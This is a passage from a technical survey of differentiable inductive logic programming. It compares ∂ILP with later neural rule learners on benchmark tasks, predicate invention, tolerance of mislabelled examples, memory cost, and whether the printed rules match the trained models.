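- The weighted sum is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.
- Merging this with the earlier value gives 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.84.

After T rounds, ∂ILP compares the values with the labels. A positive example with value v adds −ln(v) to the error, and a negative example adds −ln(1−v). The value of reachable(a,d) is 0.84, so its error is about 0.17. If the correct definition had a probability of 0.9, the value after three rounds would be 0.99 and the error would be 0.01, so gradient descent moves weight towards that definition.

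The example also shows that a model's confidence in an answer can differ a good deal from its confidence in a rule. A fourth round would raise reachable(a,d) to about 0.94, although the only definition that supports it still has a probability of 0.6. A wrong definition with a probability of 0.09, just below the cut-off for printing, could likewise raise an atom to 0.38 in five rounds.

Evans and Grefenstette chose these formulas for how well they pass on the training signal. Taking the smaller of two conditions can also define "and", but only the smaller condition gets any signal. A third definition, max(0, x + y − 1), passes on no signal when the two values add up to less than 1, as they often do early in training. The choice made a large difference to some results. On the even numbers with "odd" as the helper, every run succeeded with the formulas above, but only 34% did when a plain maximum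 replaced x + y − xy.

### What the benchmark found

The benchmark has 20 small tasks about arithmetic, lists, families and graphs. Evans and Grefenstette trained ∂ILP 200 times on each. Every run started from new random weights and, in their standard set-up, took 6,000 training steps. They counted a run as a success if its mean squared error on facts that had not appeared in training was below 0.0001.

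In seven of the tasks, the printed solution uses no invented predicate, and all 200 runs succeeded on every one of them. Three of the seven are recursive: "less than", list membership and whether one point is connected to another. The other 13 solutions do use invented predicates:

| Task | What the invented predicate means | Recursive | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies on a cycle | there is a path from X to Y | yes | 100% |
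| Even, with "odd" | X is odd | yes | 100% |
| Related | X is Y's parent or child | yes | 100% |
| Son | X is someone's brother or father | no | 100% |
| Grandparent | X is Y's parent | no | 96.5% |
| Has two children | X has a child other than Y | no | 95% |
| Next to a node of the same colour | X and Y have the same colour | no | 94.5% |
| Length of a list | Y is one more than the length of X | yes | 92.5% |
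| Uncle | X is Y's parent | no | 70% |
| Next to a red node | X is red | no | 50.5% |
| Even, with "plus two" | Y is X plus two | yes | 48.5% |
| Buzz (divisible by 5) | Y is X plus five | yes | 14% |
| Fizz (divisible by 3) | Y is X plus three; Y is X plus two | yes | 10% |

The recursion column is based on the solutions printed in the paper. The paper labels two tasks differently, marking "related" as non-recursive and the colour task as recursive. It also reports two success rates for Buzz, 30% in the text and 14% in the results table.

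Recursion alone caused no failed runs, but nine of the 13 tasks with an invented predicate had some. Invented predicates may be harder to learn because the examples only label the target, so the training signal for an invented predicate has to come through the clauses that use it, and early in training those clauses are mostly wrong too.

The cycle task needed both an invented predicate and recursion, and ∂ILP solved it every time. Evans and Grefenstette trained it on two graphs and tested it on a third. It found this program:

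```
target(X) :- pred(X,X).
pred(X,Y) :- edge(X,Y).
pred(X,Y) :- pred(X,Z), pred(Z,Y).
```

Fizz, the hardest task, comes from a children's counting game in which players say "Fizz" for multiples of 3 and "Buzz" for multiples of 5. The examples covered only the numbers 0 to 6, and the test used 7, 8 and 9. One solution was:

```
target(X) :- zero(X).
target(X) :- target(Y), pred1(Y,X).
pred1(X,Y) :- succ(X,Z), pred2(Z,Y).
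pred2(X,Y) :- succ(X,Z), succ(Z,Y).
```

Here pred2 adds two and pred1 adds three, so the target holds for 0, 3, 6 and every later multiple of three in the supplied chain of numbers. Evans and Grefenstette supplied the results of pred1 and pred2 as background facts for the Buzz task, and ∂ILP combined them into a new predicate that adds five.

They contrast this with an ordinary neural network that the programmer Joel Grus trained on the numbers from 100 to 1,024, which failed on the numbers below 100. The contrast is real, but ∂ILP had an advantage because its background facts included the successor relation, so it did not have to learn how to count.

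A 10% success rate is workable because one can train many times and keep the run with the lowest training error. If each run has a 10% chance of solving Fizz, the chance that 100 independent runs all fail is about 1 in 38,000. Choosing a run by its training error would normally favour models that have memorised the examples. Evans and Grefenstette argue that ∂ILP cannot memorise them and is "doomed to generalise", because its clauses contain no particular objects.

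That settles the matter of memorising, but a general rule can still be wrong about cases unlike the training data. The solution to "son" is an example:

```
target(X,Y) :- father(Y,X), pred1(X).
pred1(X) :- brother(X,Y).
pred1(X) :- father(X,Y).
```

Evans and Grefenstette gloss pred1 as "is male", but its definition covers only males who are somebody's brother or father. A boy with no siblings or children is neither, so the program wrongly concludes that he is not his father's son. Nothing else in the background facts would identify him as male, so the learner could not have found a better rule. A reader who trusted the gloss would expect the program to classify him correctly, and would have to read two very short clauses carefully to find the error.

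Metagol solved 17 of the 20 tasks. On "related", "connected" and "lies on a cycle", it entered the kind of infinite loop described earlier and ran until the 24-hour limit. ∂ILP is counted as solving all 20, including the tasks on which most of its runs failed. Metagol can also solve problems that ∂ILP could not, including a chess strategy task that needs predicates with three arguments. Evans and Grefenstette themselves warn that the two systems are hard to compare fairly because they need different kinds of template.

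### Mislabelled examples

∂ILP reduces an error instead of requiring its rules to fit every example, so it can tolerate a few wrong labels. Evans and Grefenstette tested this on six tasks by flipping the labels of a fixed share of the positive examples and the same share of the negatives. The flipped labels stayed the same throughout training.

With 5% of the labels wrong, the test error was zero to three decimal places on all six tasks. With 10% wrong, it was still zero on four, 0.005 on "connected" and 0.065 on "son". The text describes five of the six as perfect, which treats 0.005 as zero. With 20% wrong, the error ranged from 0.005 on "less than" to 0.171 on "son", and with 50% wrong, most of the learned rules were of little use.

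The experiment used six tasks that ∂ILP solved every time on clean data. Only "son" needs an invented predicate, and it was the first to deteriorate. Because the experiment left out Fizz, the even numbers and the cycle task, it is good evidence that ∂ILP tolerates bad labels when it learns simple rules, but very little evidence about invented predicates. ∂ILP's advantage over symbolic systems has narrowed since 2017, now that Noisy Popper and MaxSynth can also tolerate mistakes.

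Wrong labels also made the rules less definite. On clean data, a successful run put all the probability on one definition, while mislabelled data often left it spread over several. The effect can reverse when nearly every label is wrong. If someone swaps all the positive and negative examples of "even", ∂ILP learns a perfectly definite rule for "odd".

### Two programs for "less than"

For their experiments with images, Evans and Grefenstette used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They first trained a network to recognise the digits and then froze it. Its output became the starting values of a predicate called image. A picture of a 2, for instance, might give image(2) the value 0.8, with 0.1 each for image(4) and image(5). From there, soft forward chaining works as before. (When they trained part of the perception along with the rules, ∂ILP sometimes swapped the digits'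 identities.)

For the "less than" task described earlier, ∂ILP had the successor relation and a template with two invented predicates, pred1 with one argument and pred2 with two. With its variables renamed, the more readable of Evans and Grefenstette's two programs is:

```
target() :- image2(A), pred1(A).
pred1(A) :- image1(B), pred2(B,A).
pred2(A,B) :- succ(A,B).
pred2(A,B) :- pred2(A,C), pred2(C,B).
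```

Suppose the left digit is 2 and the numbers run from 0 to 5. The third line gives pred2(2,3), pred2(3,4) and pred2(4,5), among others. The fourth line joins these into pred2(2,4) and then pred2(2,5), so pred2 means "less than". Since image1 holds for 2, pred1 holds for 3, 4 and 5, and the target is true if the right digit is one of those.

The harder program came from the same template. With its variables renamed in the same way, it is:

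```
target() :- image2(A), pred1(A).
pred1(A) :- succ(B,A), pred2(A,B).
pred2(A,B) :- succ(B,A), image1(B).
pred2(A,B) :- succ(B,A), pred2(B,C).
```

If the left image again shows a 2, the third line gives pred2(3,2), because 3 follows 2. The fourth line uses that to get pred2(4,3), and then uses pred2(4,3) to get pred2(5,4). Evans and Grefenstette call this sequence a ladder. The second line then makes pred1 true of 3, 4 and 5, as in the first program.

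Both programs are correct and almost the same length. Each has four clauses, with seven conditions in the first program and eight in the second. The second is harder to read partly because its pred2 has no fixed meaning. In the first program, pred2 is the same relation between numbers whatever the pictures show. In the second, it depends on the left picture, so pred2(4,3) is true when that picture shows a 2 and false when it shows a 4. The second program's pred2 also could not be reused as background knowledge for a problem without images.

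The second program also contains a redundant condition, succ(B,A) in its second line, which both clauses for pred2 already guarantee. The second argument of pred2 is unnecessary too, because it is always the number before the first. Without the extra condition and argument, the program would simply define a number as above the left digit if it comes straight after that digit or straight after another number that is above it. The template required pred2 to have two arguments, though one would have been enough. The training error measures only whether answers are right, so training does not favour the readable program over the other.

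To test whether the rules would extend to new pairs of numbers, Evans and Grefenstette removed some pairs from the training data. If they removed the pair 2 and 4, ∂ILP saw no pictures of a 2 beside a 4. They report in their 2018 summary for a general audience that ∂ILP still had a low test error after seeing only 40% of the pairs, while an ordinary network got steadily worse as more pairs were removed. The ordinary network again had no successor relation to work from, so the result is better evidence that ∂ILP makes good use of background knowledge than evidence of what neural networks can't learn.

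The paper itself contains evidence that short programs like these are easy to get wrong. Its text describes Fizz's pred1(X,Y) as meaning that X is three greater than Y. By the printed rules it is the other way round, and the descriptions of pred2 and of Buzz's invented predicate have the same reversal. A program for recognising pictures of even numbers has a bigger problem. It accepts a picture if the number shown satisfies pred1. Zero satisfies pred1, and so does any number that comes straight after one satisfying pred2. The clause for pred2 is:

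```
pred2(Y) :- succ(Y,X), pred1(Y).
```

Evans and Grefenstette describe pred1 as "even" and pred2 as "odd". Taken literally, though, this line makes pred2 true of any number that satisfies pred1 and has a successor. Zero therefore satisfies pred2, so 1 satisfies pred1, and so on until every number counts as even. The same line appears in the journal version. It is almost certainly a misprint for pred2(X) :- succ(Y,X), pred1(Y), since a program that classified every digit as even would have failed its training examples. The line was still published beside a description that doesn't match it, which suggests that people may see the program they expect, though an anecdote is no substitute for a trial with readers.

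### Memory

∂ILP is limited to small problems because it stores values for every possible atom under every pair of clauses. Evans and Grefenstette give its two main memory requirements as 2 × n × T × S and 3 × n × C × S stored numbers, where n is the number of possible atoms, C the number of objects, T the number of rounds and S the total number of clause pairs.

The small reachable case has four objects, 33 atoms (including one that is always false), three rounds and 464 pairs, which comes to about 276,000 numbers. With 100 objects, the same template would come to about 2.8 billion. The number of atoms grows with the square of the number of objects, and the second cost grows with the cube.

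Evans and Grefenstette allowed predicates to have at most two arguments because, with 100 objects, a two-argument predicate has 10,000 possible atoms and a three-argument predicate has a million. They also left out the larger standard ILP datasets, such as Mutagenesis, where the task is to predict whether chemicals cause mutations.

### How much the template gives away

Critics of ILP often object that a person has already done the hard part by writing the template, and that the learner only fills in the blanks. Evans and Grefenstette take this seriously. Their reply is that it depends on how much the template contains, and that theirs contains less than most. To learn the even numbers with "plus two", Metagol would need these metarules:

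```
P(A) :- Q(A).
P(A) :- Q(B,A), P(B).
P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), Q(C,B).
```

The second line already gives the exact form of the recursion, and the third defines the invented relation as some other relation applied twice. ∂ILP's template for the same task has one invented predicate with two arguments. It allows one extra variable in that predicate's clause and one in the second clause for "even". It also specifies which clauses may use only background predicates, but not where any variable goes.

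The number of programs that each template allows partly supports the reply. With one invented predicate and one clause of each shape, Metagol's metarules leave at most eight programs. Under the counting rules that gave 8 and 58 clauses for reachable, ∂ILP's template leaves 3 choices for the first clause of "even", 38 for the second and 39 for the invented predicate, or 3 × 38 × 39 = 4,446 programs. That is hundreds of times as many as Metagol's, but still few enough for a computer to test one by one, and ∂ILP found a correct one in fewer than half of its runs. In return, gradient descent tolerates wrong labels and can work from a neural network's uncertain output.

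The benchmark establishes that gradient descent can find working definitions for several predicates at once, including recursive ones, and that these definitions also work for numbers and graphs outside the training data. It is much weaker evidence about invention in the fuller sense, because someone had already settled most of the questions that Kramer said a predicate inventor must answer: whether a helper predicate is needed, how many arguments it should have and roughly how complicated it should be.

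Evans and Grefenstette concede much of this, calling the need for templates "the key weakness in existing ILP systems, ours included". They also tried to do without hand-written templates by listing all possible ones, simplest first, and running batches of them on a large cluster of machines. This removes the human hint but requires an enormous amount of computing. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data (Extended Abstract)* (2018) lists templates as one of two main limitations to address, along with the reliance on networks already trained to recognise the images.

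Yu and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about Metagol, whose metarules limit what it can express and take an expert to choose. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) presents a newer way of learning logical formulas with neural networks and compares it with ∂ILP, whose format didn't suit the task. For the comparison, ∂ILP needed a filter on which clauses it generated and extra predicates to join several formulas together. The candidate rules had to be supplied as ready-made predicates, because ordinary clauses wouldn't have fit the templates. The newer method did better wherever there was some logic to learn. Because ∂ILP needed so many changes, the result is better evidence of how hard it is to adapt than of how well the original design learns.

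## Benchmark tests of larger learners, and whether the printed rules match the trained model

∂ILP needs a template close to the solution partly because it keeps a weight for every pair of clauses, and the number of pairs quickly becomes too large to store. Most later systems attach their weights to smaller pieces of a program, which lets them search many more programs with less help from the user. This can also make it harder to tell which program the trained weights represent.

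### Inventing predicates in bulk

Purgał, Cerna and Kaliszyk (2022), in *Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming in High-Dimensional Space*, give each condition in each clause its own weights. Suppose a predicate has two clauses with two conditions each, and each condition could be any of 100 atoms. ∂ILP would need a weight for every combination, or about 100 million. Weighting each clause separately would take 20,000, and weighting each condition separately takes 400.

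Purgał and colleagues use these savings to add invented predicates, up to 150 at a time. Every predicate gets the same template: two clauses, two conditions per clause, three variables, and any predicate allowed in any position, so the user no longer has to specify where recursion occurs. Spare predicates usually hurt a symbolic learner because each one enlarges the space it must search. But the team expected gradient descent to benefit from them, since it often works well when it has many weights to adjust.

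For comparison, they ran ∂ILP with the same generic template and exactly as many predicates as each task needs, because more predicates would often have exceeded the available memory. The table gives the percentage of runs whose printed program was correct on unseen examples.

| Task | ∂ILP | High-dimensional ∂ILP |
|---|---|---|
| Fizz (divisible by 3) | 0 | 91 |
| Divisible by 5, given only zero and succ | out of memory | 61 |
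| Length of a list | 0 | 25 |
| Grandparent | 0 | 38 |
| Lies on a cycle | 0 | 19 |
| Y = X + 2 | 100 | 99 |
| Y = X + 4 | 0 | 4 |
| X ≤ Y | 100 | 30 |
| List membership | 84 | 17 |

The ∂ILP column is relevant to the old complaint about templates. Evans and Grefenstette's ∂ILP solved the cycle task in every run and grandparent in 96.5% of runs when it had templates made for each task. It solved neither with a generic template, although Purgał and colleagues also trained it for only a third as many steps. ∂ILP still wins clearly on "X ≤ Y" and list membership. All the candidate definitions for those two tasks fit into one table of weights, and Purgał and colleagues describe ∂ILP's approach there as essentially a brute-force search.

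Purgał and colleagues tested whether 150 predicates help only because they amount to many attempts at once, using divisibility by 6 with different numbers of templates. With 50 templates, 60% of 100 runs produced a correct program. With five, 0.11% of 10,000 runs did. They estimate that one would have to restart the five-template version about 750 times to match the chance of success of a single 50-template run. The comparison counts runs, not computing time, and a large run takes more computing time than a small one, but a factor of 750 is hard to explain by extra attempts alone.

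The odd pair of results in the table is 61% for divisibility by 5 and 4% for "Y = X + 4", which looks easier. Purgał and colleagues think the training signal passes poorly through a clause that relates two variables by way of a third, as in "X is two less than Y if some Z lies between them". A program for "Y = X + 4" cannot avoid such clauses. A program for divisibility can, if it has enough spare predicates. For Fizz, it could look like this:

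```
fizz(X) :- zero(X).
fizz(X) :- succ(Y,X), inv2(Y).
inv1(X) :- succ(Y,X), fizz(Y).
inv2(X) :- succ(Y,X), inv1(Y).
```

Here inv1 means "one more than a multiple of 3" and inv2 means "two more than a multiple of 3". In its own solution, ∂ILP invented the relations "plus two" and "plus three" instead. The concepts a reader finds in the program can therefore depend on the learner's difficulties with training.

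With enough spare predicates, a program can also memorise the training numbers by defining "is 2", "is 4" and "is 6" one by one. This removes a protection against overfitting that Evans and Grefenstette relied on when they called ∂ILP "doomed to generalise". Purgał and colleagues say their system rarely overfits. Their figures support that for most of the arithmetic tasks, but much less for the family and graph tasks. On the grandparent task, 92% of printed programs fitted the training examples, but only 38% were right on new ones. On the cycle task, the figures were 90% and 19%.

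The raw output is long. The system prints the highest-weighted condition for every place in every template, whether or not the target uses that predicate, so 150 templates give about 300 clauses. Here is a small made-up sample of what such a listing contains:

```
even(X) :- zero(X).
even(X) :- succ(Y,X), inv7(Y).
inv7(X) :- succ(Y,X), even(Y).
inv8(X,Y) :- succ(X,Z), inv31(Z,Y).
inv9(X) :- succ(Y,X), inv9(Y).
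```

The definition of even uses inv7, and inv7 uses only succ and even, so the last two lines do not affect the target. One can trim the program by keeping only the target and the predicates it uses, directly or indirectly. Trimming cannot change an answer, but it leaves any duplicate or roundabout definitions among the remaining predicates. Purgał and colleagues show trimmed programs for the even numbers, and for divisibility by 5 they draw a graph of the dependencies between predicates. They suggest that future versions could penalise long programs, or use a language model to steer training towards "something that looks like a solution".

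### Switching conditions on and off

A neural logic network, which Payani and Fekri (2019), in *Inductive Logic Programming via Differentiable Deep Neural Logic Networks*, had introduced three years earlier, also puts weights on single conditions. It differs in letting a clause have any number of them. Each possible condition has a membership weight m between 0 and 1, which works like a dimmer switch. If the condition's truth value is x, it contributes the factor

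1 − m(1 − x)

and the value of the clause's body is the product of all the factors. When m is 1, the factor is x, so the condition counts in full. When m is 0, the factor is 1, so the condition has no effect. A condition with truth value 0.2 and membership 0.5 contributes 0.6, which corresponds to no ordinary logical rule.

The second clause of "less than" has 18 possible conditions. ∂ILP would assign weights to the 153 ways of choosing two of them, whereas 18 membership weights cover all 262,144 possible subsets. The user still chooses the number of clauses and of extra variables, but no longer their shape. Predicates can also have more than two arguments. From the numbers 0 to 6 and the predicates zero, inc (add one) and add, the system learned to multiply:

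```
mul(A,B,C) :- zero(B), zero(C).
mul(A,B,C) :- mul(A,D,E), inc(D,B), add(E,A,C).
```

Anything times zero is zero, and A times B is A times the number before B, plus A. Payani and Fekri also print a learned program for sorting short lists, with up to six conditions in a clause. Both of its clauses call sort, so forward chaining derives nothing from them without a starting fact, for example that an empty list is already sorted. The printed program contains no such fact, so a reader has to guess what the trained system started from.

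Payani and Fekri do not report success rates on ∂ILP's benchmark, so their results can't be used to compare the two systems. They instead tested the network on larger datasets, scoring it by the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure with a maximum of 1 that suits data with few positive examples. On a film dataset it scored 1.00, against 0.90 for the best rival, but its score fell to 0.76 when they turned recursion off. On a dataset about who advises whom in a university department, it scored 0.51, against the best rival's 0.91. The film result is good evidence that recursion can matter outside toy problems. The paper is weaker evidence about predicate invention, because neither the multiplication program nor the sorting program contains an invented predicate.

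### Generic rule shapes in layers

Hierarchical rule induction, from Glanois, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Rule Induction*, keeps metarules but uses the same few for every task. Glanois and colleagues call them proto-rules, because one pattern covers several metarules: the second argument of each condition is optional. One of the four is

```
H(X,Y) :- (B1(X,Z), B2(Z,Y)) or B3(X,Y).
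```

The system arranges invented predicates in layers, with one predicate per proto-rule in each layer. Predicates in a layer can use the supplied predicates and those in lower layers, and recursive versions can also use their own layer. Every predicate and every blank in a proto-rule has an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. The closer a predicate's embedding is to a blank's, the larger the predicate's share in filling that blank. Softmax turns these similarities into a score for each predicate-blank pair.

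Glanois and colleagues prove that three basic proto-rules, given enough layers, can express every program whose clauses have at most two conditions and whose predicates have one or two arguments. This guarantees that the model contains a solution, but not that gradient descent will find it.

The system succeeded in all ten runs on 12 of the 15 tasks taken from ∂ILP. One of the 12 was "next to a red node", where ∂ILP's success rate was 50.5% even with its own template. The other three tasks were all arithmetic. The system solved the even numbers with "plus two" in 40% of runs and Fizz in none. On Buzz, every run succeeded in training but only 40% succeeded on new data. Glanois and colleagues point out that the generic proto-rules made the system's job harder than ∂ILP's. With 20 people in the family tree, the system took 89 seconds to learn grandparent, while two other neural systems took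 1,441 and 3,331 seconds.

They also tried it on Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs, where it learned to identify objects from their relations to other objects. One learned program was:

```
vase(X) :- (aux(X,Y), flowers(Y)) or False.
aux(X,Y) :- (True, on(Y,X)) or with(X,Y).
```

The words True and False fill places that the rule didn't need. Without them, the program classifies X as a vase if there are flowers on it or it is with flowers. This rule is easy to follow, but it would also misclassify a table with flowers on it as a vase. Another rule classifies anything on a kite or a laptop as a logo. Both rules rely on things that often appear together in the photographs, and a real advantage of printing the rules is that a person can quickly see this.

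### Reading a program off soft weights

A reader learns about the model from the printed rules only if the model uses them. During training, all these systems compute with blends of rules. Printing a program means replacing the blend with definite choices, usually by keeping every clause above some probability or only the most probable option.

∂ILP uses a threshold of 0.1. Suppose that the correct definition of a predicate has probability 0.91 and a wrong one has 0.09. Suppose also that the wrong definition derives some false atom from the background facts in every round of forward chaining. Each round then changes the atom's value from x to

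x + 0.09 − 0.09x

which multiplies its distance from 1 by 0.91. After ten rounds the value is 1 − 0.91^10, or about 0.61. If 0.5 is the dividing line between true and false, the model has counted the atom as true since the eighth round. The printed program omits the wrong definition and never derives the atom at all.

Training would normally correct this. If the atom were among the negative examples, a value of 0.61 would add 0.94 to the error, and gradient descent would reduce the weight on the wrong definition. The discrepancy can remain if the training examples do not include such atoms, some labels are wrong, or training stops too early. In Evans and Grefenstette's successful runs on clean data, all the probability ended up on one definition, so the threshold discarded nothing.

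Keeping only the most probable option can produce a wrong rule even when the model's answers are perfect. Suppose a model is learning whether two points have an edge between them in either direction, with half the weight on a definition that accepts only edges from X to Y and half on one that accepts only edges from Y to X. Every connected pair gains 0.5 in the first round, and its value is above 0.999 after ten rounds. Pairs without an edge stay at 0. The error is then almost zero, so further training has little effect on the weights, yet either definition alone misses edges that run the other way. ∂ILP's threshold would print both definitions, which together are correct.

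### How large the measured gap is

Purgał and colleagues tested for this by measuring how often the trained model was right on new examples and how often the program with the highest weights was right under ordinary true-or-false logic. The table gives both percentages for five tasks.

| Task | ∂ILP, model | ∂ILP, printed | High-dimensional, model | High-dimensional, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
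| Edge in either direction | 100 | 19 | 94 | 94 |
| Connectedness | 100 | 24 | 41 | 40 |
| Has two children | 100 | 61 | 100 | 74 |
| Next to a red node | 90 | 46 | 99 | 94 |
| Even | 94 | 70 | 99 | 92 |

On the first task, which used clean data, ∂ILP's trained model was always right, but its printed program was wrong four times out of five. Clean data therefore do not guarantee that the printed rules match the trained model. Purgał and colleagues used looser templates than Evans and Grefenstette and stopped each run as soon as its error fell to 0.001, which could have allowed the kind of blend just described. They do not analyse the failed programs, so this explanation is a conjecture.

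The ranking also depends on whether the printed programs or the trained models are tested. High-dimensional ∂ILP beats ∂ILP on the first two tasks when the printed programs are tested, but loses on both when the trained models are tested. Evans and Grefenstette measured their own success rates by running the model with its learned weights, so those rates apply to the model rather than the printed program.

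High-dimensional ∂ILP has smaller gaps on these tasks, perhaps because of how it merges rounds. It keeps the larger of an atom's old and new values, whereas ∂ILP combines them as x + y − xy. A wrong definition with a probability of 0.09 therefore contributes 0.09 no matter how many rounds follow. In the edge example, every genuine edge would stay at 0.5, and training would continue because of the remaining error. Purgał and colleagues chose this operation to keep the training signal from fading over many rounds, and the two systems differ in too many other ways to attribute the smaller gaps to it.

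Glanois and colleagues also report both kinds of score, and on the 15 small tasks the soft model and the printed rules succeeded equally often. When they trained the system to recognise cars in photographs, the printed rules did worse. Accuracy fell from 0.63 to 0.49 when training started from random embeddings, from 0.75 to 0.60 with embeddings from another rule learner, and from 0.65 to 0.45 with embeddings from the language model GPT-2. Precision fell too, but recall rose in all three cases, which suggests that the printed rules label more objects as cars than the soft model does.

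These figures compare the trained model and its printed rules with the correct answers, which is a looser test of whether the two match than comparing them with each other. If a model is right 65% of the time and its printed rules 45%, they must disagree on at least 20% of cases and could disagree on as many as 90%, because each could be wrong where the other is right.

Researchers who extract rules from ordinary neural networks more often measure how well the rules agree with the network, which they call fidelity. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) picks out neurons that respond strongly to one class of input and finds the best cut-off for each. A predicate is true when its neuron is above the cut-off, and a decision tree combines these predicates into short rules. On four small benchmarks, the rules agreed with the network on 90% to 93% of inputs. On one of them, an older method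 called ECLAIRE had the same accuracy as *NEUROLOGIC*, 84.6%, but agreed with the network on 87.4% of inputs, compared with 90.8% for *NEUROLOGIC*.

Geng and colleagues also report a case where shorter rules are less faithful. On another benchmark, ECLAIRE used about 48 clauses to reach 94.7% agreement, while their method used about six to reach 92.7%. They state that such brevity "directly enhances interpretability and readability", but they measured the rules' length, not whether anyone understood them better.

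The confidence printed beside a rule in Neural LP, an earlier system that learns chains of relations from large collections of facts, partly reflects how the system stores its weights. Neural LP effectively gives each position in a chain its own weights and multiplies them to get a rule's confidence. The top rule has the highest-weighted relation in every position, and the second rule differs in only one position. *DRUM* (2019) shows that the second rule must therefore share a condition with the first, whether or not the second rule is true. Neural LP gave high confidence to "if B is A's brother, then B is A's son" because the top rule for "son" also used brother. For both "son" and "wife", two of its top three rules were wrong.

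### Narrowing the gap

Glanois and colleagues add a penalty to the training error that pushes each matching score α towards 0 or 1. The penalty is proportional to α(1 − α), which is 0.25 for a score of 0.5, 0.09 for 0.9 and about 0.01 for 0.99. They also add random noise to the scores and reduce it during training, partly to help the model reach a readable solution. They used these measures in the car experiment too, so the measures don't guarantee that the printed rules will match the model.

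A more direct approach is to make the model's choices definite during training. *Predicate Neuron* (Konstantoulas, Loi and Sgarbas, 2026) describes a unit whose logical operation depends on a single number, θ. The unit computes "and" when θ is below 0.25, "or" from 0.25 up to 0.75, and "exclusive or" from 0.75 upwards. A tiny change in θ usually leaves the operation unchanged, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. The unit therefore computes its output with the selected operation but calculates the training signal for θ as if it were using a smooth blend of all three.

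With θ at 0.3, for example, one setting of the blend would be about 62% "or", 37% "and" and 1% "exclusive or". Given one true input and one false one, "and" gives 0 and the other two give 1, so the blend would output about 0.63, while the hard version outputs 1. In hard mode, the operation read off a unit is the one it computed. That removes one source of mismatch, but the inputs can still come from ordinary neural layers with no written definition. Konstantoulas and colleagues tested the units mainly for accuracy and training speed, and they say reliable convergence to solid logical structures is still a challenge for the field.

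Logical neural networks leave the weights soft but restrict what they can do. In the version that Sen, de Carvalho and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks*, use to learn rules, the "and" of two values x and y is

β − w1(1 − x) − w2(1 − y)

cut off at 0 and 1. Training adjusts β, w1 and w2 within limits. The user picks a level α, such as 0.9, above which a value counts as high, and values below 1 − α count as low. The limits ensure that two high inputs always give a high output and that one low input always gives a low one. With β = 1.2 and both weights at 1.25, for instance, inputs of 0.9 and 0.9 give 0.95, and inputs of 0.1 and 1 give 0.075. Between the two levels, the function can take whatever shape fits the data.

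A reader can therefore rely on an "and" in a printed rule whenever the inputs are clearly high or clearly low. There is no such guarantee for the predicates in the rule, which are determined by a separate set of weights whose only restriction is that none may be negative. If several predicates keep substantial weight, printing only one of them still misrepresents the model.

In a small test, Sen and colleagues trained the network to steer across a five-by-five grid with obstacles. The learned rule was to go south if the target lies to the south and there is no obstacle immediately south. Each place in the rule had weight on a single predicate, so the printed rule and the model can hardly differ. In the larger tests, the network fills in missing facts in big databases by combining all the possible chains of relations between two entities, each with its own weight. The paper prints seven example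 rules, one of which predicts the regions where a film was released from the places where its crew members got married. That rule is easy to read, but it doesn't show how much the chain contributes to a given prediction.

Sen and colleagues call their rules "highly interpretable", citing the small number of nonzero weights and the examples. They report no test with readers and no comparison of accuracy before and after extraction. Payani and Fekri likewise say that the learned function can be read directly from the membership weights, but they don't report how the printed rules score on their own. After training, they delete any condition whose removal leaves the training error unchanged. This shortens the rules, but the check covers only the training data.

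Another way to choose rules is to test them on the known facts instead of relying on the weights. In *Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics*, Gao, Inoue and colleagues (2022) read candidate rules off the trained network at thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. They then compute each candidate's precision on the known facts, which is the share of cases meeting the rule's conditions in which its conclusion also holds. On the small benchmarks they kept only rules with a precision of 1. Their system completed 20 of 22 tasks and ran out of memory on the other two. On large databases with missing facts, they accepted rules with a precision of 0.3.

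They score the extracted program itself, so their accuracy figures describe the rules that people would read. The network now only suggests rules, and it no longer matters much whether its outputs match theirs. The interpretation of invented predicates is less reliable. In one illustration, Gao and colleagues take a rule that X is Y's grandparent if X is the mother of someone who is Y's father. They split its two conditions between two rows of weights and interpret the rows as two clauses defining an invented predicate, "parent". If "parent" were defined as "mother or father", the rule would accept all four kinds of grandparent. But the network joins the rows with "and", so it accepts only a father's mother and does not compute "parent". The final programs do not use this interpretation, so the benchmark results stand.

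Johnson, Kerce and Fekri (2025), in *GLIDR*, distinguish more explicitly between the printed rules and the trained model. Their system learns rules whose conditions can branch and form loops, and they describe its soft mode as an approximation that need not match any particular rule. They say that extracting a rule generally loses some performance, and that the loss depends on how far the weights have settled. The extracted rules kept what they call significant predictive performance.

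GLIDR's printed rules can also differ from the trained model even when every weight has settled. GLIDR can learn a rule that looks recursive, such as "X is connected to Y if X has an edge to Z and Z is connected to Y". But it checks "Z is connected to Y" only against the known facts, not against conclusions it has drawn from the rule. Suppose the facts include edges from a to b and from b to c, and the only known connection is from c to d. GLIDR can derive that b is connected to d, but not that a is connected to d. Prolog would derive both from the same printed rule.

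## Demonstrations on images, games and robots

Most of the learners described so far start from facts that people wrote as symbols. Cameras, games and robot joints supply numbers instead, so a system must decide from those numbers whether a predicate is true. Researchers have built invented predicates for these settings from three kinds of material, and the kind determines what a person can inspect.

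Some invented predicates have a written definition in terms of predicates that people supplied, like inv in the grandparent program. Others are neural predicates, which consist of a network's weights and have no written definition. The rest are short pieces of ordinary code, which often send a question in English to a vision-language model (an AI model that takes images and text as input and outputs text). People can read the question, but they have to test the model to find out what it outputs.

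### Written definitions for pictures

NeSy-π invents predicates for classifying computer-generated pictures of spheres, cubes and cylinders on a table. In a 2023 workshop paper, *Neural-Symbolic Predicate Invention*, Sha, Shindo and colleagues tested it on patterns such as "two pairs", where four objects form two matching pairs. An object detector first finds each object's shape, colour and position. People supply predicates for these properties and for the distance and direction between two objects. NeSy-π builds new predicates from the supplied ones and passes them to αILP, a gradient-based rule learner for images that cannot invent predicates itself.

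The journal version, Sha, Shindo and colleagues' *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Invention*, describes how candidates arise and survive.

1. NeSy-π starts with a rule that accepts any picture containing an object, and adds one condition at a time, such as "the first object is red".
2. It gives each rule two scores. P is the rule's average confidence on the positive pictures, and N is 1 minus its average confidence on the negative ones. It ranks rules by P × N.
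3. It takes the best rules and joins two or more of them with "or" to define a new predicate. From n rules it can make 2^n − n − 1 predicates, which is 4 for three rules and 1,013 for ten.
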